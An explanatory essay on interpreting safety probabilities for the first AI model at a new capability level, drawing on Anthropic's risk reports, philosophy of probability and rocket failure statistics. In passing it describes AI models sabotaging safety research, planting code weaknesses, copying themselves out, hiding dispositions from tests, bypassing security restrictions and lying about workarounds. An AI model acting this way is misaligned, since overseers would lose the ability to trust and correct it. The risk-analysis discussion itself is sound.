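# What a safety probability means for the first AI model at a new capability level

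## An unprecedented model and the probability asked of it

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged the risk from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which contains the judgement, also reports that the new model was a larger advance over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier releases had been over theirs. Anthropic therefore gave the good record of earlier models less weight than before, and had to say how likely a failure was in a kind of system that nobody had yet run for long. Philosophers of probability disagree about what such a statement means, and the answer affects what could count as evidence for it.

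Anthropic uses the model heavily for its own coding and data generation. The rating covers the risk that the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with the company's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. For instance, it might skew the results of safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or copy itself to an outside server. The rating excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released but still rated it riskier than the others, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults.

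"Very low" comes without a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used the phrase in October 2025, when it rated the sabotage risk from the company's models of that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic therefore used "very low" for models that it ranked differently. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 records that the company then moved to "low" in August 2026. Readers can use these phrases to rank risks, but can hardly derive a quantity from them.

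### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

A capability level is a band of ability at which new kinds of harm become possible. Sometimes a developer sets the boundary in advance. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. In other cases, the boundary is a clear jump over earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. The company also found the model very good at cybersecurity work, a skill that made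 it better at getting around restrictions.

Misalignment means that a model has goals or dispositions that its developer did not intend and would reject. A secret plan would qualify, but so would a habit of ignoring instructions whenever they get in the way of finishing a task.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from older branches of engineering, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how it carries over to frontier AI. The argument supports a single top-level claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Developers can support such a claim by arguing that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is able to do it but can be trusted not to. Published standards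 for cars and aircraft software set how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves.

Probability can enter a safety case in two easily confused ways. A developer may put a probability inside the claim, such as "the chance that cyber misuse costs more than X billion is at most Y%", and a reader may ask how confident to be that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If one in twenty of the forecaster's past sunny predictions failed, and that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in tomorrow's prediction. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather. A developer can trade one kind of probability against the other, since a bold claim (no risk at all) warrants less confidence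 than a modest one. But the forecaster's 95% came from a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable run of safety cases for models at a new capability level.

A single-case probability is the probability assigned to one particular event or system rather than to a long series of them, such as this patient's chance of surviving an operation or the risk from Mythos Preview. A reference class is the group of past cases people use to estimate such a probability. For the patient, it might be everyone who has had the operation, or only patients of the same age who had it at the same hospital, and those two groups can have quite different survival rates.

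### Unprecedented by degrees

Strictly speaking, every model has precedents. Mythos Preview belongs to the class of all computer programs, the class of all language models, and the much smaller class of models that Anthropic has trained by broadly similar methods. One could count failures in any of these. But in April 2026 there were no earlier examples in the class that seemed to matter most for this risk, models capable enough to do serious damage inside a company and perhaps to hide it. Records from weaker models provide rather little evidence about such models, because a weak model that did no such damage may just have been unable to.

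The number of comparable cases depends on the question. Evaluators can look at years of similar models to judge whether a new model will refuse to write an abusive message, but they have far less evidence about whether it would conceal sabotage for months.

How unprecedented a model is also depends on how far it advances on earlier models. By August 2026 Anthropic had two models beyond the later Claude Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2, and it was using Model 2 heavily inside the company. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Each was the most capable model Anthropic had built at the time, so in that sense they were equally unprecedented. Model 2 was less unprecedented in the sense that matters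 for risk, because Anthropic already had models close to it in capability, which was not the case for Mythos Preview.

### Four events behind one percentage

Suppose somebody now puts a number on it and says that a new model carries a 1% risk. There are at least four different events that the 1% might concern:

- the model gives a harmful output to a given input;
- a training process of this kind yields a model with dangerous goals;
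- this finished model already has dangerous goals;
- a year of deployment leads to serious harm.

An example about a car, with invented figures, shows how much these can differ. A factory fits a faulty brake line to one car in every hundred. A faulty line fails on one hard stop in a thousand, and a sound one never fails. The owner brakes hard 500 times a year. One brake failure in ten causes a serious crash, and after any other failure a garage finds the fault.

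| Event | The same event for the car | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful output to a given input | The brakes fail at the next hard stop | 1 in 100,000 |
| Training yields a model with dangerous goals | The next car off the line has a faulty brake line | 1 in 100 |
| This model already has dangerous goals | The car in the owner's drive has a faulty brake line | 1 in 100, for an owner who knows only the factory's record |
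| A year of deployment leads to serious harm | Brake failure causes a serious crash within the year | about 1 in 2,500 |

All four numbers describe the same car, and the largest is a thousand times the smallest. The last one also has to be stated for a specific time period. Over a single month, it would be about 1 in 24,500. Anthropic's sentence rating Mythos Preview doesn't specify a time period.

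The second and third rows start with the same number but differ. Whether the next car will have a faulty line is open until the factory builds it. The car in the drive already has one or does not, and the "1 in 100" reflects what the owner does not know. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an explanatory article from an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and slapped against a wrist. The coin has already landed, so the uncertainty about which way up it lies is a fact about the person rather than the coin. If a mechanic looks under the car and finds nothing wrong, the owner should think a fault less likely in that car, while the factory's rate stays at one in a hundred.

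Anthropic's documents contain statements about each of the four, though the company does not sort them this way. For outputs, its automated monitoring caught Mythos Preview being dishonest about forbidden workarounds, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%), where a completion is one stretch of the model's output. This rate is an average over many different inputs, and Anthropic found that the workarounds occur when the model runs into technical obstacles. The probability could be much higher for an input that sets up such an obstacle.

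Anthropic wrote that its development pipeline "tends to produce" models without dangerous, coherent goals of their own, which describes a process that could be run again. It also concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown dispositions that would increase the risk. This second claim is about a single finished model, whose dispositions are already settled even if no one has observed them all. The headline rating, "very low", concerns harmful outcomes in the world.

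Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to keeping the middle two apart. One of its claims, based on how the company trained its newest models, is that this training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive hidden misalignment. The next, based on tests of the finished models, is that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "unlikely" to be present. The two claims rest on different evidence and differ in strength, as conclusions from the factory's record and the mechanic's inspection would.

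The four events are only partly a chain that begins with dangerous goals and ends in harm. Along the routes Anthropic considered, a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so good monitoring can keep the fourth probability well below the third. But a model can also cause harm without having a dangerous goal. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would bypass a security restriction just to finish a task, leaving a permanent vulnerability.

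A car factory with a 1% fault rate produces about one bad car in every hundred, so most owners never get one. An AI model differs here because training produces a single set of weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour), and the developer runs copies of that set everywhere. If the weights contain a dangerous disposition, every copy has it, even if it shows only in rare circumstances. A 1% chance of such a disposition is therefore closer to a 1% chance that the factory has to recall every car.

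### Three readings of the number

Specifying which event the 1% refers to still leaves open what kind of fact the 1% is. Philosophers have given several answers, and three matter most here.

On the **frequency** reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a given property, so "a 1% risk of failure" means that one case in a hundred fails.

On the **propensity** reading, a probability is a physical tendency, of a certain strength, for a set-up to produce an outcome. A coin-tossing device is a chance set-up, a repeatable arrangement with propensities to produce heads and tails.

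On the **credence** reading, a probability is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in heads is one half would bet on heads at even odds, and someone whose credence in failure is 1% would bet on failure only at odds of 99 to 1 or better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts the field a little differently, grouping frequencies and propensities together as accounts of physical probability, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within a given time, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It separates a person's own degree of confidence ("it will probably rain this week") from the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, as geological data might support an earthquake forecast. Both of these bear on credence, because one can ask what somebody believes and also what the evidence entitles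 them to believe. When Barrett and colleagues write of confidence in a safety case, they mean degree of belief, a usage they take from the safety-engineering researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

AI developers use "propensity" to mean a model's tendency to behave in some way, such as cutting corners. Philosophers use the word in a different sense, so "behavioural tendency" is a safer name for what developers mean. A model's tendency to cut corners might also be a propensity in the philosophical sense, but showing this requires an argument.

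### Changing a probability in the light of evidence

The mathematics is mostly common ground. In the usual version, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability of *A* given *B* is then the probability of both together divided by the probability of *B*:

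P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*), provided that P(*B*) is greater than 0.

People use this formula to revise a probability when evidence comes in, which is called Bayesian updating. In the formula, the prior is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

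Suppose the mechanic inspects the car in the drive, and the inspection catches four out of five faulty brake lines and never fails a sound one. Among 10,000 cars from the factory, 100 have a faulty line. All 9,900 sound cars pass, and so do 20 of the faulty ones. So 20 of the 9,920 cars that pass are faulty, and if the car in the drive passes, its probability of having a faulty line drops from 1% to about 0.2%.

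The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 99. A pass has probability 0.2 if the line is faulty and 1 if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is one fifth. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 495, or a probability of 0.2%, as before.

One problem with a reassuring result like this one is that the inspection may be weaker than it looks. If faulty cars passed as often as sound ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a pass would not change the probability of a fault, however many times the mechanic repeated the inspection. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview. Its tests and its review of real use found no coherent dangerous goals, but Anthropic noted that the model might still have harmful dispositions that it had hidden or that the tests had never triggered. The company was moderately confident that the model lacked the skill to hide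 them reliably. It accepted some remaining risk that the tests had failed to trigger them, because no assessment covers every situation a model will meet. In Bayesian terms, Anthropic was arguing that the likelihood ratio was well below 1, though it did not say how far below.

The prior may also be wrong. If the factory had fitted faulty lines to one car in ten, the same inspection result would have left a probability of about 2.2%, eleven times as high. The rules of probability can't settle which prior is right, because they determine how probabilities combine but leave nearly all the starting values open. The car's owner could take the 1% from the factory's records. Anthropic had no such count for models like Mythos Preview, and drew its prior from how people were using the model, its experience with earlier models, and reasoning about how training might go wrong.

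## Frequencies when the class is empty

The car owner in the earlier example could look up the factory's records and learn that one car in a hundred has a faulty brake line. On the credence reading, those records are evidence about the owner's car, but on the frequency reading, "a 1% chance of a faulty line" just means that 1% of the cars have one. The frequency reading is attractive for safety work because anyone can count cars, and two people who count the same cars get the same answer whatever they believed beforehand. But a developer with the first model at a new capability level has no other models at that level to count.

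### Counting what has happened

The English logician John Venn developed the frequency reading in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Its simplest version, which philosophers call actual or finite frequentism, defines the probability of failure in a class *C* as a plain ratio:

P(failure in *C*) = (members of *C* that fail) / (all members of *C*)

Let *C* be the models at a capability level that no model has yet reached. Before the first one exists, the share of failures in *C* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Once it exists, *C* has one member, so the share can only be 0 or 1. If that model turns out to be harmless, its probability of failure under this definition was 0, and an evaluator who estimated 1% was wrong, as was one who estimated 60%.

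Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997, and several of them bear on a case like this. Under finite frequentism, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, even though a coin that is never measured still has a diameter. A coin tossed only once has a probability of 0 or 1, however it is weighted. In a class of ten tosses, the probability can only be a multiple of one tenth, and a nonzero risk as small as one in a thousand requires a class of at least a thousand members.

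Hájek also objects that frequencies can mislead. When a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten, people attribute the result to luck. A finite frequentist has to say that the probability of heads in that class was 0.7, because finite frequentism defines probability as the observed frequency. A reviewer of a developer's safety record would want to know whether the developer was lucky that its first three models caused no harm, but on this view luck could not have played a part.

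The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that single cases have no probability. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928), he gave probabilities only to "collectives", endless series of similar events in which the share of each outcome settles towards a fixed value, and in which no rule for picking out events in advance would change that value. An insurer can speak of the death rate among forty-year-olds, but for von Mises the probability that a particular forty-year-old will die this year has no meaning, even for someone who knows that person's health in detail. He would have said the same of a 1% risk from a particular model. His position is consistent, but it gives no number to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

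### Imagining endless repetitions

Another version of frequentism, hypothetical frequentism, defines the probability of failure as the share of failures there would be if the same arrangement repeated without end. If *f* is the number of failures in the first *n* repetitions, the probability is the value that *f*/*n* approaches as *n* grows. On this view, a coin tossed only once can still have a probability of one half of landing heads, and a first model can have a 1% risk of failure if one in a hundred models from endlessly repeated training would fail.

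In 2009 Hájek published fifteen arguments against this version too. One is that nobody can observe an endless series, and frequencies were attractive because they could be observed. Even a long record doesn't determine the limit, because adding a million failures to the start of an endless series would leave its limit unchanged.

A harder problem is whether there is any fact about what the imagined series would contain. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. Hypothetical frequentists can't use the coin's one-half chance of heads to argue that it wouldn't, because the frequency in the series is supposed to explain that chance.

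The frequency also depends on the order of the cases. Suppose an endless series of coin tosses alternates between heads and tails, so that the share of heads approaches one half. If we list the same tosses with two heads before each tail, the share approaches two thirds, and we never run out of either. Real tosses at least happen in some order, but somebody has to choose one for imaginary training runs.

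The imagined repetitions are also stranger for a first model than for a coin toss, because the second run would no longer produce the first model of its kind unless the developer somehow forgot the result of the first run. If developers learned from each run, the failure rate would change as the series went on, and the limiting rate would describe a mature technology instead of a first attempt. Someone also has to decide what stays the same between runs. If everything does, including the random starting values, every run presumably produces the same model and the probability is again 0 or 1. A developer who states a hypothetical frequency of 1% should therefore describe the series as well as give a reason to believe the number.

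### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In practice, most people who use frequencies find a group of past cases and apply its rate to the new one. Venn saw that a case can belong to two groups whose rates conflict. Suppose, he wrote, that nine in ten English people who live in Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten consumptives who live there benefit. John Smith is English and consumptive, so the first rate suggests he should stay away and the second suggests he should go.

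The philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered a rule for such cases in *The Theory of Probability* (1949 in English). He thought that, strictly speaking, only classes have probabilities, but that people may apply a class's frequency to one of its members as a working bet. They should use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be consumptive English people in Madeira, if enough of them had gone there to provide such statistics. If not, the rule cannot determine which class to use, because neither of the two wider classes is narrower than the other.

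The rule works well for a common operation, where a hospital can narrow the class to patients of the same age and condition and still have hundreds of them. For a first model, each step towards relevance costs cases, and the last step, to models at the new capability level, leaves none. An evaluator who follows Reichenbach has to stop one step earlier, at models that were too weak to do the harm in question. That class may have excellent statistics, but they concern the wrong thing. (What the record of a model's own predecessors can still show depends on how the models resemble one another, which Reichenbach's rule doesn't cover.)

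Venn's conflict also recurs. The new model might belong both to the class of models from a careful developer and to the class of models that can run for days without supervision. If those classes had different failure rates, and too few existing models belonged to both, the rule would give no answer.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that replacing frequencies with another interpretation of probability doesn't escape the reference class problem, which is that an event's probability can change with how one classifies it. He finds forms of the problem in the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations as well. Some versions of those theories avoid it, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions.

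Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of an event could be if it has a different value under each description. He answers that probability always connects two things, an event and a condition. A model has one probability of failure given that it comes from a careful developer and another given that it can run unsupervised for days, and the two don't conflict because their conditions differ. The epistemological problem is how to know which of these conditional probabilities to act on. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and a developer faces it before a release.

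### First attempts as a class of their own

A frequentist has a good reply when no earlier model has reached the new model's capability level. The new model still belongs to the class of first attempts, and there are records of many of those. If one in ten first attempts goes wrong, that frequency applies to the new model because it is a first attempt too.

Rocket regulators already reason this way. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, part of the US federal launch rules, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most one per 10,000 launches. To calculate that number, the operator needs the probability that the rocket will fail, even for its first flight. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, section 450.131 requires the estimate to account for the outcomes of all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar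 circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own record.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, explains how to do this in a draft advisory circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. The FAA's notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), invited comments until 24 September 2025. In April 2026 the circular was still not on the FAA's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*. Following the circular is voluntary, but the regulation behind it is binding. The three proposed amendments described in Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) concern other sections.

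In the draft, a "vehicle" is a design, not one physical rocket. Small changes, such as refined guidance software, leave a design's record intact, while a large upgrade makes some or all of it irrelevant. The operator then:

1. chooses criteria of similarity and collects the flights that meet them;
2. divides those flights into phases that match the new vehicle's;
3. scores each phase as a success, a failure or a partial failure;
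4. tests whether the criteria pick out a group with a distinct failure rate;
5. settles the final set, giving less weight to flights that resemble the new one less.

Besides hardware, operators should consider how thoroughly a developer tests, how mature its safety organisation is, and whether it prefers to fix weaknesses before launch or learn from failed flights. According to the FAA, developers that take the second approach generally have more failures in their early flights. A vehicle's class can also change during a flight. A winged vehicle returning from orbit might share a class with capsules while it is under the heaviest loads, but not while it is gliding.

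The fourth step guards against classes chosen to give a convenient answer. The criteria have to make sense in advance (putting every fourth flight in a separate group would not), and the results should differ by more than luck would explain. The draft's example uses the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, of which 19 in 67 (28%) failed. It divides these flights into three groups according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. In one group, 10 of 14 flights (71%) failed. In the other two, 4 of 27 and 5 of 26 failed.

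To compare the groups, an analyst adds half a failure and half a success to each group's record and plots how plausible each failure rate is. (The curve is a beta distribution based on a "Jeffreys prior".) The first group's curve centres on 70%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The other two centre on 16% and 20% and largely overlap. So the draft treats the first group as a real class and the difference between the other two as possible noise.

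This method is only partly frequentist, because the operator's judgement settles the weights and the first choice of criteria, and the half-failure and half-success are a prior. Once the new vehicle has flown, operators commonly use Bayesian updating to combine its record with the older flights. But the draft still checks the method against results. If the method predicts a 5% failure rate for a rocket's first stage, and two successive first-stage failures come fewer than about 13 flights apart, the operator should reconsider it.

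### One in ten

The best-known count of early launch failures comes from NASA, in Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). They found 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 1 in 10, among the first two flights of new launch vehicles from experienced developers since 1980. The 5th and 95th percentile confidence bounds are 1 in 16 and 1 in 7. They made the count because engineers' models, which usually describe a mature rocket, had predicted far fewer early failures than occurred.

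The bounds apply to the average of the class, however tight they look. Suppose half the vehicles had a 2% chance of failing and the other half 18%. The average would still be 10% and the bounds would be much the same, but 10% would be wrong for every vehicle. Cross and Vesely note that the bounds do not reflect how good a particular developer's testing and quality control are. They also warn that vehicles with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier vehicle has.

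The bounds also do not cover the choice of class. Several official or semi-official counts of early flights give figures ranging from 10% to 73%.

| Early flights of new rockets | Failures | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |
| Experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% | 2005 guide |
| New operators | 19 of 67 | 28% | 2025 draft circular |
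| New operators, highest-risk group | 10 of 14 | 71% | 2025 draft circular |
| Operators with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% | 2005 guide |

The second and last rows come from the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). Its figure for experienced developers is nearly three times NASA's. The guide covers rockets worldwide, while NASA's 151 flights are of American rockets. In the guide, a developer is experienced if it has produced at least one rocket with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less, while NASA requires five successful launches. NASA also counts an existing rocket as a new vehicle if it has changes such as a new engine or a different set of boosters. More than two dozen of its entries are for versions of the Delta rocket, and a variant of a proven rocket is an easier first attempt than an entirely new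 design.

The problem with Reichenbach's rule also arises in the guide. It lists five factors that might make circumstances similar, including the vehicle's design, the team's experience and the country, but says that sorting the flights by all five may be impractical because there are so few. It relies mostly on the developer's experience. To allow for the limited data, it uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval as the baseline, which is about 86% for inexperienced operators and 40% for experienced ones. These figures are deliberately cautious, which suits a regulator who wants to protect people on the ground, but they are higher than a best guess would be.

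Cross and Vesely also show how to make the estimate more specific to a particular rocket while keeping enough cases to count. They count failures of engines, stage separations, avionics and other elements separately, then combine the rates to match the new design. A hypothetical two-stage rocket with five liquid engines and two solid motors has an estimated failure probability of 13.4%, somewhat worse than the average because it has more elements that can fail. If some of its parts have already flown on other rockets, the estimate falls to about 9%. The calculation assumes that the elements fail independently, which is easier to defend for a fairing and an engine than for the parts of a neural network, because training shapes those parts together.

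### What an AI count would need

To build a similar table for AI models, people would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Under the law for rockets, a failure occurs when a vehicle doesn't complete a phase of normal flight, or when something abnormal shows that a stage or its debris could come down outside the normal trajectory, on that mission or a similar future one. A satellite that reaches the right orbit and then doesn't work isn't a failure. A fault that did no harm does count if it would probably have been dangerous on a different route. Operators can score some faults as partial failures. If a booster leaks fuel during two burns but is lost only after landing, each burn can count as half a failure and half a success.

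Counting AI failures would require similar decisions. If a model bypassed a security restriction to finish a task but caused no damage, a rule like the one for rockets would probably count that as a failure, because the same behaviour could do serious harm elsewhere. Anthropic's sabotage rating leaves out honest mistakes and misuse by people, but another developer might include them. Each of the four events behind a "1% risk" would need its own count.

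The count would also require a list of first models. Including every release would make the list long, but most releases are small upgrades, and counting them would lower the failure rate, as counting variants may have done for rockets. Including only clear jumps in capability would leave few cases. A million conversations with one model, like a million flights of one design, add to that model's own record but don't add another first model to the list.

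A short record of first attempts can't support a very low failure probability, even if none of them failed. The draft circular's method adds half a failure and half a success to the record, so after *n* first attempts without a failure, the average estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Ten such attempts give about 4.5%. An estimate of one in a thousand would take 499, and the AI industry will not have 499 distinct capability levels to count. So a developer who gives a figure of one in a thousand for a new model must be relying on something besides the record of first attempts.

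Finally, failures have to be visible to be counted. A rocket that breaks up usually does so within minutes of launch, in view of cameras and tracking radar. A successful flight is nearly as easy to recognize, and engineers learn a lot from it. Cross and Vesely lower the estimated failure probability of their hypothetical rocket from 13.4% to 7% after one flight without failure, and to 1.3% after ten. A month in which nobody notices sabotage by an AI model is much weaker evidence of safety. If only half of all failures are detected, the true rate is twice the recorded one. A model that can hide what it does may have a clean record whatever its failure rate, and counting more such models would not help.

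### Classes from outside AI

Someone who can't fill a class with AI models can look for precedents elsewhere. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, does this for a much larger event than one model's failure, the extinction of humanity by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). The exercise collects past events that the arrival of such an AI might resemble and asks how often they ended in extinction. These are the averages for four of the classes over fifty years:

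| Class | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species that die out when a far more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening beforehand | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to extinction | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The arithmetic mean of the risk is more than a thousand times as high for the first class as for the last. Within the first class, the geometric mean, which a few high values affect less, is about a thirteenth of the arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff's probabilities of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

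Counting past cases helps little when the event has never happened, as with the class of threatening inventions. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. To get a positive number, Freitas-Groff starts from the same prior as the rocket circular. The result then depends heavily on how many inventions are listed, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that what counts as threatening is subjective. One calculation uses individual inventions and another uses broad categories. The estimates range from 0.6% to 6.3%, although they draw on the same history.

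Freitas-Groff calls the figures rough and offers them as a starting point for further argument. Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own and the argument makes no progress. The document replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. For example, people who start from what humans did to other animals should worry more than people who start from asteroids.

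That reply is fair, and the range does make it harder to treat either extreme as obvious. But the frequencies don't show which class is more plausible. Whether a powerful AI is more like a new species than a new machine depends on what goals it has, what it can do and how much control people keep over it. Someone who already knew those things about a new model would have much less need for reference classes such as asteroids.

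## Propensities and the set-ups that could have them

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a physical tendency of the arrangement that produces an outcome. He had been a frequentist, but quantum physics led him to look for probabilities that apply to single events. In an example he published two years later, someone repeatedly throws a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, but swaps in a fair die for two or three throws. Those throws belong to a series in which a quarter of the results are sixes, but the chance of a six on each of them is one sixth, because a different die produced them. Popper concluded that the probability belongs to the die and the way of throwing it, and that this set-up has its tendency even if nobody uses it more than once.

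Treating the probability as a propensity appears to help a developer with the first model at a new capability level, who has no other models at that level to count. The developer instead has to find a set-up that could produce the failure and work out how strongly it tends to do so.

### Many trials or one

According to *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Popper says in some passages that a propensity produces a frequency over many trials, and in others that it produces the outcome of a single experiment. Later philosophers divided between these two views. In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys describes a long-run propensity as a system's disposition to produce certain frequencies under certain test conditions, and a single-case propensity as its disposition to produce a certain outcome.

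In Donald Gillies's long-run propensity theory, a coin-tossing device has a tendency to give about half heads if someone repeats the toss many times. This resembles hypothetical frequentism, except that the tendency is a property the device has now. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, considers Gillies's theory the most accomplished of its kind, one that aims to make probability statements directly testable.

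James Fetzer and David Miller hold single-case theories. Fetzer treats a conditional propensity as the strength of a causal influence. Miller treats it as a tendency of the whole world at a given time to develop in a certain way. In *Single-case probabilities* (1991), Miller argues that the propensity account is the only existing objective one that makes proper sense of single cases, though the article also sketches a rival.

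The choice between these theories matters a great deal for a first model. A long-run propensity is testable, but it belongs to repeatable conditions and, strictly speaking, doesn't give a probability to a particular trial. A single-case propensity does give one, but we can learn little about its strength from one trial.

### The same word in AI testing

In AI testing, a "propensity evaluation" measures how readily a model behaves in some way, rather than whether it can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give the model a role, such as health assistant) and posed multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For each prompt and question, they measured the probability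 that the model would choose that answer.

Each of those probabilities could be a propensity in Popper's sense, because it belongs to a definite set-up of model, prompt and question. The model's behavioural tendency is a summary of many such probabilities, and its value depends on which prompts and questions the testers include. Propensities in the philosophical sense belong to particular set-ups, and a new model is involved in at least four that might have them.

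### Picking the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. A random number generator picks a token according to these probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the network scores the candidates for the next token.

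Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and −4. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1 in 9,200. At a temperature of 0.5, the third token's probability drops to about 1 in 67 million. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

For a fixed model, input and temperature, anyone with the weights can compute the chance of each token exactly, even if the model is the first of its kind and has never failed. The chance of a whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens. The chance of a harmful answer is the sum of the chances of all the answers that would count as harmful. This sum is just as definite, but there are far too many answers to add up, so researchers have to estimate it.

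Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a deterministic rule, so the next token may already be certain to anyone who knows the generator's state. Miller's theory takes in the state of the whole world, so on that theory the chance might be 0 or 1. A long-run theorist can leave the generator's state out of the description of the set-up, as people do with the exact motion of a hand throwing dice. Unintended randomness can also affect a model's output. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between runs at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1, and still 7.8% at temperature 0. Small differences in how the hardware carried out the arithmetic may explain the flips at temperature 0.

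### Estimating rare outputs

Research on very rare outputs began with a different source of chance, the random choice of inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0, so that the same input always gave the same output, and drew inputs at random from precisely defined distributions, such as strings of Python tokens. They estimated the probability of a particular output token in cases where it was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running small models on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that simple counting would almost always have given zero.

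Their most successful methods used importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for this by weighting each input that produces the output by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the input's probability in the original distribution and *q* is its probability in the altered one. An input that is a thousand times as common in the altered distribution therefore gets a weight of one thousandth.

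Importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They also tried fitting a distribution to the network's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail, which doesn't require finding such an input. This was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests. They remain interested in it because it could offer new ways to make rare outputs less likely, whereas importance sampling essentially leads back to the familiar method of training the model on inputs that cause the failure.

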